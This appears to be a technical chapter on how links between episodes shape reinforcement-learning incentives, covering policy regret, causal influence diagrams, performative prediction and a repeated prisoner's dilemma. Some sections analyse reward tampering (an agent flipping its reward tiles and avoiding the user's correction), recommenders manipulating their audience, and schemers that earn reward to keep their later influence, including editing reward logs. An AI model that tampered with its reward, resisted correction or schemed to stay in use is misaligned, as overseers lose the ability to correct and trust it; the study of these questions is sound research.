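*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) proposes a measure that does count such effects. In its setting, an agent chooses an action Xₜ in each of T rounds and receives a loss fₜ between 0 and 1, which can depend on all the actions so far. The *adversary* is whatever sets the losses, and it need not be hostile. It is *oblivious* if only the current action affects the loss and *adaptive* if earlier actions can too. In the *bandit* version of the problem, the agent sees only the loss of the action it took. Each round can be treated as a one-step episode whose reward is the negative of the loss.

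Both measures subtract the loss of a constant comparison action y from the agent's loss, and use the y that makes the difference largest.

| | Expected loss of the agent | Loss of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard regret** | E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ)] | E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)] |
| **Policy regret** | E[Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, Xₜ)] | Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y, y) |

Standard regret compares the agent with one that takes action y in round t after the agent's own past actions. Arora and colleagues object that this describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the agent's actions while the agent secretly plays something else. Policy regret compares the agent with one that has played y from the beginning, against an adversary that has reacted to those plays. The two regrets are equal if the adversary is oblivious.

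Their first theorem uses an extreme example to show how far apart the measures can be. Let p be the probability that the agent's first action is y. Every action has a loss of 0 in the first round. From the second round on, the loss is 1 if the first action was y and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent does later. In the terms used for hidden conditions, the carried state is the first action, and it never changes.

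The agent's expected loss is p(T − 1). Its standard regret is zero, because changing its action in any single round would not have changed that round's loss. But an agent that always played some other action would have had no loss, so the policy regret is also p(T − 1). (Arora and colleagues write pT, but the first round has no loss.) The adversary can pick the agent's most likely first action as y, which makes p at least 1/2 if there are two actions. Over 1,001 rounds, the policy regret is then at least 500. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the agent takes the only action that matters before it has any information.

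Standard regret can favour harmful behaviour. Suppose one action always leads to a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the agent then does. An agent that keeps repeating this action loses 1 in almost every round, but standard regret assigns every comparison action the same loss in those rounds, so the agent's regret stays bounded.

### Adversaries with bounded memory

Low policy regret is possible if the adversary has *bounded memory* m, meaning that the loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. The repeated dilemma has m = 1, as does a switching cost, which is a penalty for changing actions.

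For this case, Arora and colleagues convert an existing bandit algorithm into one with low policy regret. They divide the rounds into *mini-batches* of τ rounds, with τ larger than m. The algorithm chooses one action per batch, repeats it τ times, and then receives only the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers only the repeated action, so the loss is the same as if the agent had always played it. If the original algorithm has a standard regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the new one is at most

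τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original algorithm's regret over T/τ batches, scaled up because each batch lasts τ rounds. The second covers the m rounds at the start of each batch in which the adversary's losses can still depend on actions from the previous batch. The third covers an incomplete batch at the end.

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. For a good bandit algorithm, R(J) grows like √J, so the first term grows like √(τT). The two terms balance when τ is about T^(1/3), and the policy regret then grows like T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the best batch length is 100 rounds and the policy regret is about 10,000. The standard regret of the original algorithm would be about 1,000.

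In the repeated dilemma, batches of three are long enough to make cooperation the better choice:

| Average reward per step | Batch of three defections | Batch of three cooperations |
|---|---|---|
| **After a batch of defections** | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| **After a batch of cooperations** | −1/6 | 0 |

The batch moves the objective boundary from the end of each step to the end of every third step, so the unit that the algorithm scores now includes most of an action's later effect.

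Arora and colleagues left open whether a better rate than T^(2/3) was possible. For switching costs, *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) proves a lower bound that matches T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors, for losses between 0 and 1. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the intuition. In the hardest cases, an agent can find out which action is better only by switching between them. If it switches about T^(2/3) times, the switching costs add up to about T^(2/3). If it switches much less often, it cannot identify the better action and loses about T^(−1/3) per round, which also adds up to about T^(2/3) over T rounds.

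In *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, Gan (2026) found the exact rate, which is (T/log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Playing one action for each whole batch is therefore slightly suboptimal. Gan's algorithm switches at random times within a batch and gives more weight to losses observed near a switch.

### Opponents that remember earlier policies

The same definitions apply to longer episodes. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games in which every episode starts in the same state, but the opponent chooses its policy in response to the policies the agent has used so far. The record of those policies is therefore the state carried between episodes. Policy regret compares the agent's return with the return a fixed policy would have earned if the opponent had responded to that policy instead.

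If the opponent's memory is unlimited, policy regret can again grow in proportion to the number of episodes. Even with bounded memory, the agent may need a number of episodes exponential in the episode length if the opponent's way of responding can change between episodes. If the opponent's way of responding stays the same, the regret can still grow with the number of possible policies, which is usually enormous. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore also assume that the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and then achieve a policy regret of order √T over T episodes.

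*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) obtains the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the agent sees the state only partially. This is consistent with the T^(2/3) bound for bandits, where the losses can change arbitrarily over time, because the opponent here follows a fixed rule that the agent can learn. An opponent memory of m episodes adds only a term of order mH log T to the bound, where H is the length of an episode. The agent keeps each policy for long stretches, so it rarely has to wait for the opponent to forget an old one.

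### Both measures in the repeated dilemma

Over T episodes of the dilemma, with T at least 2, the two measures are:

| | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | T/2 − 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | T/2 | 0 |
| **Cooperate until the last episode, then defect** | (T − 1)/2 | −1/2 |

An agent that always defects has no standard regret, because cooperating in any one episode, given the same past, would have earned 1/2 less. Compared with always cooperating, however, it earns 1/2 more in the first episode and 1/2 less in every later one, for a total loss of T/2 − 1. The plan in the last row has negative policy regret because it is compared only with constant actions and does better than either of them.

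No sequence of actions keeps both standard regret and policy regret low. Each cooperation adds 1/2 to standard regret, and each defection adds 1/2 to policy regret, except that a defection in the last episode subtracts 1/2 from policy regret. The two regrets therefore add up to T/2 if the agent cooperates in the last episode and T/2 − 1 if it defects.

De Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, describe the same problem in the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma. An opponent that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, so its current move serves as the carried state. Constant defection is the best response to any fixed sequence of opponent moves. An algorithm that minimizes standard regret therefore learns to defect, even though its defections cause the opponent to defect. Their remedy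 resembles mini-batches. The agent follows one strategy for several rounds, increases the number of rounds each time it returns to that strategy, and judges the strategy only by the rewards it earned while using it.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that standard regret and policy regret can be incompatible in general, using an example in which the last two actions matter. It also shows that the conflict disappears in games where both players use algorithms that have low standard regret and are *stable*, meaning that a few different moves by one player would change the other's later play only slightly. Tit-for-tat is not stable, since a single defection completely changes its next move.

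### Choosing a benchmark

If the agent's actions have no effect on later episodes, the two regrets are equal. This holds with full resets and with a hidden condition that changes on its own, such as the state that flips with probability 0.1.

If the actions have later effects and the total reward matters, policy regret or the continuing score is the better measure. The robot that wears out its motors by running every day has zero standard regret even as its rewards decline, because on any given day running still earns more than walking. Sharma and colleagues recommend the continuing score for agents that go on working where they learn. They recommend the deployment score when a task takes many attempts to learn and nobody can provide resets once the robot is in use.

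Standard regret, which takes each episode's starting state as given, suits judging how well an agent handles the situations it meets, whether or not it caused them. It also avoids penalizing the agent in every later episode for one early action whose effects it could not have known.

A designer may also want to leave later effects out on purpose. A recommender system that is scored on predicting clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away users who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues regard the second method as a form of cheating. Policy regret would count it against a recommender that it had not created an easier audience for itself. Standard regret compares it with other recommenders on the audience it has. (Whether training on such a score produces a system that ignores later effects depends on the learning rule.)

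Standard regret does not penalize a recommender that drives users away. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences and giving it an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the first, because preferences also change for good reasons, such as a sound argument. A designer who wanted the audience to stay the same would have to measure changes in it separately.

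## Drawing the links between episodes as a causal graph

A causal graph separates the ways an agent's effects can pass from one episode to the next, whereas regret measures the reward lost through those effects without separating them. A household robot can change the room it will work in tomorrow, the task it will be given or, through training, the policy it will follow. Each of these is a separate arrow in the graph. One can then check which arrows a reset removes and which of the remaining arrows lead to a reward included in the objective.

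### Causal influence diagrams

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, which sort the nodes into three kinds. The agent sets the *decision nodes* and maximizes the expected sum of the *utility nodes*. All other variables are *chance nodes*. An arrow into a decision node means the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before choosing, and every other arrow represents a causal effect.

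An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets the variable X to the value x from outside. It can change variables downstream of X but not those upstream, so effects run only along *directed paths*, chains of arrows that all point the same way. In one example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts affect the user's opinions, and both affect clicks, which are the system's utility. The path from posts through opinions to clicks may give the system an incentive to change the user's opinions.

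Suppose a variable X responded as if the agent had taken some other action, while everything else responded to the action it actually took. If this would change the expected utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

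In a two-episode version of the repeated dilemma, the first action a₁ is the decision and the sum of both rewards is the utility. The best a₁ is to cooperate. If the carried state w₂ responded as if the agent had defected, the second reward would fall by 1, so there is an incentive on w₂. If the utility is only the first reward, the same change does not affect it, so there is no incentive on w₂.

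The criterion is more useful for ruling incentives out than for finding them, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another, and the actual dependence may be zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses diagrams only to show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal. The graph also doesn't show how strong a dependence is. If the objective gives the second reward a weight of only 0.1, the path through w₂ is still there, but the effect is too weak to make the agent cooperate.

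### Two episodes, one arrow at a time

A graph of two consecutive episodes needs nodes for the policy's parameters θ, the carried state w, the actions a and the return G, each indexed by episode. In this graph, a single node represents all the actions of an episode.

1. The parameters θ₁ set the probabilities of the actions a₁. If the agent can observe the carried state, w₁ also has an arrow to a₁.
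2. The actions a₁ and the carried state w₁ determine the return G₁, apart from chance.
3. The actions a₁ and the old carried state w₁ determine the new one, w₂.
4. The learning algorithm computes θ₂ from θ₁, a₁ and G₁.
5. In the second episode θ₂ sets the probabilities of a₂, and a₂ and w₂ determine G₂.

The repeated dilemma lacks two of these arrows. There is no arrow from w₁ to a₁ because the agent observes nothing, and none from w₁ to w₂ because the new state is the last action. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar graph for two rounds of a bandit problem, in which the second policy depends on the first action and its reward.

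Two more nodes complete the picture. One is the choice of the next task or the next data, c₂, and the other is the evaluator, e₂, which turns behaviour into reward. It may be a program, a trained model or a person. The first episode can then reach the second return by four routes:

| Route | Path | Does a full environment reset remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment state** | a₁ → w₂ → G₂ | Yes |
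| **Learner** | a₁ → θ₂ → a₂ → G₂ | No |
| **Later tasks or data** | a₁ → c₂ → G₂ | Only if the reset also fixes how tasks are drawn |
| **Evaluator** | a₁ → e₂ → G₂ | Only if the reset also restores the evaluator |

A full reset draws w₂ from a fixed distribution, which removes every arrow into w₂. It leaves the learner's parameters unchanged, since training could not accumulate otherwise. A chess program, for example, starts each game with a new board but with parameters that its earlier games helped to set. Notes or other memory that an agent keeps between episodes also link earlier episodes to later ones in this way.

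The news recommender that Krueger and colleagues simulated has two kinds of links between episodes. Showing an article to a user raises interest in its topic among users of that type, which changes how they click later. How much the top article interests users also affects how likely they are to return, which changes who arrives next. Restoring every user's interests would remove the first link, but the recommender would still affect which users arrive.

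For the evaluator, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two tiles store the reward for each kind of object, and stepping on a tile switches its value between −1 and +1. The designer wants diamonds, but the values start out wrong, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Visiting the user's tile corrects them. An optimal ordinary agent sets both values to +1 and pushes both kinds of object into the goal area. In the original example, all this happens within one episode. If the tiles kept their values while the rest of the grid reset, switching one to +1 would raise the rewards of later episodes as well.

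One remedy is for the agent to judge future states by its current reward function, so that changing the tiles no longer raises the reward it counts. But the tiles still affect what the agent will do later, because its later actions will follow whatever reward function is then in force. An agent that takes this into account avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if all its later actions would serve the current reward function has no reason to avoid the user, and in this grid it ends up gathering diamonds. Removing the direct path through the evaluator is therefore not enough if a second path runs through the agent's later behaviour.

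### From a path to an incentive

Under this criterion, an objective can give an agent an incentive to affect a later episode only if a directed path runs from its present action to a later return that the objective counts. A designer can therefore remove the incentive by breaking the paths or by not counting later returns. Resets break the paths for only some of the four routes, while an objective boundary removes the incentive for all of them because later returns no longer count.

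Farquhar and colleagues use this argument for MONA, in which each step has its own objective. They prove that an agent trained this way has no control incentive on any later state or reward, whereas an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has a control incentive on all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence its approval for the current step, for instance by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. In their loan experiment, an arrow also runs from the later decision to the approval node, so the agent can affect a counted reward through that decision.

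An agent can affect a variable that it has no incentive to affect. For example, a myopic agent that always defects in the repeated dilemma sets the next state to "defect" every time, although its objective gives it no reason to influence that state.

The criterion covers only one decision, but two episodes contain at least two. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways around this. The first is to assume that the policy for every other decision is fixed. But policies do adapt, and this assumption removes the learner route from the two-episode graph. The second is to treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then we can no longer tell which episode's action an incentive belongs to.

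### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Even a complete graph of the environment leaves open what a learning algorithm will do in it. Krueger and colleagues separate three claims:

- An incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would increase performance.
- It is *revealed* to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
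- The learner *pursues* it if it actually behaves that way.

For example, a recommender can have an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. A myopic algorithm may never detect that its choices change the audience, so the incentive is present but hidden. Another algorithm might detect this effect and still not exploit it, because working out which articles drive people away is too hard or because improving its predictions increases reward more. Similarly, in supervised learning, fitting the test data would improve the score, and researchers hide that incentive by keeping the test data from the learner.

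The environment's graph, the sizes of the effects, and a decision about which rewards count as performance together determine whether an incentive is present, but not whether it is revealed. The sizes matter because the graph would still contain the path to the next reward even if cooperating lost more reward now than it gained later. Whether the incentive is revealed depends on how the algorithm turns experience into updates, so two algorithms in the same environment can differ in whether they reveal it. Some learners with a myopic objective learn to cooperate in the dilemma.

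Krueger and colleagues use "incentive" slightly differently from how it is used with influence diagrams. In their account, an agent with a discount factor of 0 still has an incentive to cooperate, because cooperation raises its later rewards, and the myopic objective is meant to hide that incentive. In an influence diagram whose only utility node is the current reward, the incentive does not exist. Krueger and colleagues' description is safer when the training process might respond to more than its stated objective.

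### The policy as a common cause

Two episodes can also be correlated without a directed path between them. If both run with the same parameters θ, then θ is a *common cause* of a₁ and a₂, with an arrow to each. Someone who does not know θ and sees the agent cooperate in one episode should think cooperation more likely in the other, even if the two run at the same time in separate copies of the environment. This correlation disappears when θ is known and fixed.

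In the repeated dilemma the common cause makes the present action evidence about the previous one, and so about the state the agent is in. Suppose θ is the probability of defecting and is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. An agent that cooperates now then has an 82 percent chance of having cooperated last time, and an agent that defects now has an 18 percent chance. Three different calculations give three different comparisons of the two actions:

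| Expected reward per episode | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Observing the action in one episode** | −0.18 | −0.32 |
| **Intervening on the action in one episode** | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Intervening on the policy in all episodes** | 0 | −0.5 |

(The last row leaves out the first episode, whose starting state a coin decides.)

In the first row, cooperation looks better even though it lowers the reward of the episode it occurs in, because agents that cooperate tend to have cooperated before. Intervening on a single action cuts the arrow from θ to that action, so the action no longer carries information about the previous one, and defecting gives 1/2 more reward. Intervening on θ changes every action, including the one that sets the state, and cooperating gives 1/2 more reward.

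*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same three operations to distinguish theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, causal decision theory intervenes on it, and functional decision theory intervenes on the rule that produces it. One of the paper's cases is a prisoner's dilemma against a twin that runs identical source code, where it is debatable whether changing one's own policy also changes the twin's. The repeated dilemma can be analysed without settling that question, because the other player is the same agent one episode earlier, and it affects later episodes through ordinary causation.

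The first two rows explain why a log of actions and rewards can mislead a learner. If the learner credits each action with the average reward that accompanied it, it may credit cooperation with reward that came from a state produced by earlier cooperation.

### Nodes for the rules themselves

Kenton and colleagues use the graph itself to distinguish changing one episode from changing all of them. They give every ordinary variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which sets how the variable depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. When episodes repeat, an intervention on a mechanism applies in all of them, so the agent can learn about it and adapt. An intervention on an ordinary variable applies in one episode after learning has finished, when the agent can no longer adapt.

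They build on this to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A frozen policy usually doesn't meet this definition, but a policy together with its training process can. The same idea gives a test for whether a system influences later episodes *because* of the effect it has there. In the repeated dilemma, one could retrain the learner with a coin flip setting the carried state in every episode. A learner that maximizes the long-run total would switch from cooperating to defecting, which would show that it had cooperated for the sake of the later reward. A learner that defects under both rules influences the next episode only as a side effect.

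Mechanism nodes also reveal an error that an ordinary influence diagram can hide. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user, instead of for real clicks. The diagram then has no path from the posts through the user's changed opinions to the utility. But designers usually train such a model on past users, whose clicks reflect the effects of earlier recommendations. People's reactions to recommendations then shape the model, which shapes the reward, and the recommender adapts to how people can be influenced. The link runs through the evaluator and data from earlier episodes. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the prediction must concern the original user, for example by estimating the clicks on each post as if it were offered alone. Two designs with the same diagram can therefore create different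 incentives. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis on such a diagram is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that *Discovering Agents* never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can draw the same causal model with or without mechanism nodes, and the procedure for finding agents detects an agent only when those nodes are included. Reading "mechanism" as "whatever stays fixed across episodes" makes the term concrete, but it requires choosing the episode boundaries first.

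### Selection as a route between episodes

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) treats θ₂ as the outcome to predict, whereas so far it has been an intermediate step towards a later return. The paper describes a trained AI as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations inside the AI that affect what it does. A simple one might make a robot reach for rubbish whenever it sees some. The nodes of the paper's graph are possible consequences of the actions a pattern produces, and one of these consequences is that the pattern influences behaviour once the AI is in use. To estimate how strongly training favours a pattern, one works out which actions it would produce and how much those actions contribute to its having that later influence.

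In the basic graph, reward links episodes. A coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded actions more likely, along with the patterns that favoured those actions. This is the learner route, described in terms of the patterns it carries between episodes.

Three kinds of motivation can do equally well under this selection:

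- *Fitness-seekers* aim at their own later influence or at something that closely causes it, such as reward.
- *Schemers* want something that their later influence would help bring about, such as a long-run goal, and seek reward as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives, such as passing tests or pleasing the reward model, that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

An AI might be motivated to get a high number in the log file that records its reward. If its best option is to pass the tests, passing them is a common cause of a higher logged number and a higher reward in training, so training strengthens the motivation. If it can edit the log directly and does so, the logged number rises but the reward used in training does not.

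An agent can care about later episodes even if no objective counts them. A schemer earns reward in this episode to keep its influence in later ones, and a strictly per-episode reward selects for it as long as it earns as much as its rivals. The path criterion therefore limits what the objective gives an agent reason to do, but not what the resulting agent may want. Farquhar and colleagues likewise note that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning. Mallen and Shlegeris go further and say that, in their model, rewarding the process instead of the outcome does not make schemers less fit.

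Developers could tell some of these motivations apart by credibly offering an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, but an AI that seeks its own later influence would decline in order to stay in use.

A motivation that selection favours may still be unlikely to emerge. The model may never try the best-rewarded behaviour during training, and the outcome also depends on what the model learned before reinforcement learning and on which motivations are simpler or faster to compute. Mallen and Shlegeris treat these factors as something like a prior probability, which selection then updates.

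The basic graph leaves out several processes that can shape an AI's motivations. Developers test a model, change the training and try again, which selects against motivations they can detect and perhaps for those they can't. AIs that share a memory may pass ideas to one another, and those ideas can spread for reasons other than reward. An AI's own reflection may also change what it wants. The most serious omission for a graph of episodes is path-dependence. If an early penalty stops an AI from ever trying a certain trick again, later training cannot reward a subtler version of it. One typical episode cannot represent this, because the effect of each update depends on all the updates before it. The graph would need a chain of parameter nodes, one for every episode.

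## What a per-episode learning rule optimizes when episodes are linked

A learning rule can score each episode separately even when earlier episodes influence the start states of later ones. An agent can then raise its average return by acting better from the start states it gets or by making better start states more likely. The gradient of long-run performance, the direction in which a small policy change raises it fastest, is the sum of two terms, one for each way of raising the return.

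### Two terms in one gradient

Let θ be the policy's parameters. Let d_θ(w) be the long-run share of episodes that begin with carried state w while the parameters stay at θ, and v_θ(w) the expected return of an episode that begins there. The long-run return per episode is

J(θ) = Σ_w d_θ(w) v_θ(w)

This has the same form as a score with a chosen weight for each starting state, except that the weights now depend on the policy. By the product rule,

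∇J(θ) = Σ_w d_θ(w) ∇v_θ(w) + Σ_w v_θ(w) ∇d_θ(w)

The first sum, the *within-episode term*, measures the gain from better behaviour with the start-state distribution held fixed. The second, the *cross-episode term*, measures the gain from a better start-state distribution with the value of each start state held fixed. Under Huang's homogeneity condition, every policy has the same start-state distribution, so the cross-episode term is zero and the gradient equals the within-episode term.

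In the repeated dilemma, let p now be the probability of cooperating (in earlier sections it was the probability of defecting). An episode has an expected return of (1 − p)/2 after cooperation and −(1 + p)/2 after defection. In the long run a share p of episodes begins after cooperation, so

J = p(1 − p)/2 − (1 − p)(1 + p)/2 = (p − 1)/2

Raising p lowers both expected returns at a rate of 1/2, so the within-episode term is −1/2. It also shifts episode starts from the worse state to the better one, whose value is higher by 1, so the cross-episode term is +1 and the total is +1/2. The agent learns to cooperate if its learning rule follows the total gradient, but to defect if the rule follows only the within-episode term.

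### What a policy-gradient update estimates

Policy-gradient algorithms run the current policy and make actions more likely in proportion to the return that came with them. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, the update after a one-step episode is proportional to

G · ∇log π_θ(a)

where G is the episode's return and π_θ(a) the probability of the action taken. The factor ∇log π_θ(a), called the score, points in the direction that makes this action more likely. In a longer episode the scores of all its actions add up.

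The formula has no term for the environment. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its start state, actions and transitions, so its logarithm is a sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they do not contain the policy's parameters, θ. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) assumes more broadly that only the policy depends on θ and everything else is constant.

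With a carried state, this assumption still holds within the episode but fails at its start, because d_θ(w) depends on θ. An exact gradient would include the extra term G · ∇log d_θ(w), whose average is the cross-episode term. REINFORCE omits this extra term, so its average update equals only the within-episode term.

The dilemma is small enough to check this by hand. If the parameter is p itself and p = 1/2, the score is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, and the four cases are equally likely.

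| Previous action | Present action | Reward | Score | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | Cooperate | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| **Cooperate** | Defect | 1/2 | −2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | Cooperate | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| **Defect** | Defect | −1/2 | −2 | +1 |

The average update is −1/2, both overall and within each pair of rows, so the average shift towards defection is the same after a good start as after a bad one.

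A good start adds 1 to the reward whatever the agent then does. This shifts the update by +2 if the agent cooperates and by −2 if it defects, and the two shifts cancel because the agent is no more likely to cooperate after a good start than after a bad one. The same holds for any p, since the score averages to zero:

p · (1/p) − (1 − p) · 1/(1 − p) = 0

The inherited reward adds noise to the update. At p = 1/2 the variance of the update is 1.25, and it falls to 0.25 if the learner first subtracts the part of the reward that the previous action had already determined. Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance and leaves the estimate unbiased (*Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models*, 2026).

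Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), raises a doubt about this argument. In his version of the dilemma, an agent can take a reward of 1 for itself each day or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. Suppose training reinforces an action according to how far the reward exceeded expectations. An agent that wakes up to a good day gets much more than it expected, so perhaps training reinforces whatever policy leads to good days.

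On average, the update pushes the policy towards defection. If good and bad days are equally likely and the agent cooperates half the time, its expected reward is 5.5. On a good day, cooperating brings 10, which is 4.5 above that expectation, and defecting brings 11, which is 5.5 above. Multiplying these differences by scores of +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting gives an average update of −1. On a bad day, cooperating falls 5.5 below expectation and defecting 4.5 below, so the average update is again −1. Chance can still move the policy towards cooperation for a while, but the expected update does not keep it there.

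### Changes that break the cancellation

With fixed parameters, the previous and the present action are independent draws, and the start carries no information about the action. Updating between episodes does not spoil this for REINFORCE, because each score uses the probabilities in force when the agent acted. A memory of the previous action would not spoil it either, provided that the score used the probabilities given that memory. Other changes do matter:

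- **Credit that crosses the boundary.** If the learner adds the next episode's reward to the return, the expected push becomes −1/2 + 1 = +1/2, which is the total gradient. A programming error that fails to cut the return at the boundary would have this effect.
- **Actions that follow the hidden state.** Suppose a faulty controller repeats the previous action with probability c, and the update ignores this. Good starts then coincide with cooperation more often than the scores allow for, and the expected push is c − 1/2. Above c = 1/2, a rule that counts only the present reward teaches cooperation.
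- **A baseline that contains later rewards.** If the learner subtracts the average reward of ten consecutive episodes, that average includes the next reward, which cooperating would have raised. For every choice except the last in the batch, the push becomes −0.55 instead of −0.5, so here the error favours defection.
- **Comparison of whole policies.** A procedure that runs several policies and keeps the one with the highest reward gives each policy credit for the starts it made for itself.

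### Stable and optimal solutions

The same split appears in supervised learning. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it expects a default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower loss on D(θ). It is *performatively optimal* if no other parameters θ′ give a lower loss on D(θ′) than θ gives on D(θ). Repeatedly retraining on the latest data can only settle at a stable model, because each round treats the current distribution as fixed.

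One of their examples is a biased coin. A feature x is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, so ε measures how strongly the prediction influences the coin. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

For μ = ε = 0.2 and x = +1, the stable model predicts a 75 percent chance of heads, which is correct. The optimal model predicts 83 percent when the true chance is 77 percent. Its expected loss is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because a more extreme forecast makes the coin easier to predict.

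In the dilemma, always defecting is stable because it is the best response to the starts it produces, but always cooperating is optimal. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data change only slightly when the model changes and the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount). Their theorem does not apply here because the return in the dilemma is linear in p for any fixed start, and the stable and optimal solutions are at opposite ends of the range of p.

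Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend only on the current model. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, add a carried state. The new distribution is d′ = Tr(d; θ), where d is the previous distribution and Tr a fixed rule. This covers loan applicants who learn of a new scoring rule at different speeds. If the rule reacts mildly enough, keeping one model in use leads to a single lasting distribution, which plays the part of d_θ. Brown and colleagues call a model optimal if it has the lowest loss on its own lasting distribution, and they show that stable and optimal models differ by at most

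2Lε / (m(1 − ε))

Here ε limits how strongly the new distribution reacts to the model and to the old distribution, L limits how fast the loss changes with the data, and m is the minimum curvature of the loss. Carried state also makes the condition for guaranteed convergence of retraining stricter. With squared error, ε must be below 1/2, compared with below 1 when there is no carried state.

A slowly changing state also spreads the benefit of an action over many episodes. Suppose the dilemma's state takes the value of the last action with probability only 0.1 and otherwise stays as it was. The two terms of the gradient are still −1/2 and +1. But cooperating now raises the next reward by only 0.1 on average, the one after by 0.09, and so on, and these gains take seven episodes to make up for the immediate loss. A rule that counts only one later episode would still learn to defect.

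*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes this stateful problem as a decision process in which the state is the current data distribution and the action is the choice of a model, which makes it a meta-MDP. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to data that depend on every model used so far. A sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. Standard regret makes the same comparison, while policy regret also accounts for how the data would have changed if the fixed model had been used.

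### Performative reinforcement learning

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extends these ideas to MDPs whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy in use. Its method repeatedly finds the best policy for the current environment, deploys it and lets the environment react. The method converges to a stable policy when a penalty term is added and the environment reacts mildly.

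The more recent *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) aims at the optimum and derives the full gradient for such environments. This gradient consists of the ordinary policy-gradient term, one for the change in transition probabilities and one for the change in rewards. The dilemma fits this formula if we average over the hidden state, so that an action's expected reward depends on p. The ordinary term is then −1/2 and the reward term +1.

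Their algorithm needs a differentiable model of how the environment responds to the policy. On a small grid task, it reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 rounds. The 2023 method settled almost at once, with hardly any change in behaviour between rounds, but its return stayed near 0. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental result, because it allows a shortfall of order 1/(1 − γ), the same order as the largest possible difference between two policies.

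In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) use no model of how the environment responds. They try slightly different policies, let the environment react to each, and compare the results. In the dilemma, policies with p = 0.6 and p = 0.4 have long-run returns of −0.2 and −0.3. Dividing the difference in return, 0.1, by the difference in p, 0.2, gives the total gradient, +1/2. Their proof that the method reaches the optimum assumes that the environment reacts smoothly and that a penalty term is strong enough to outweigh this reaction.

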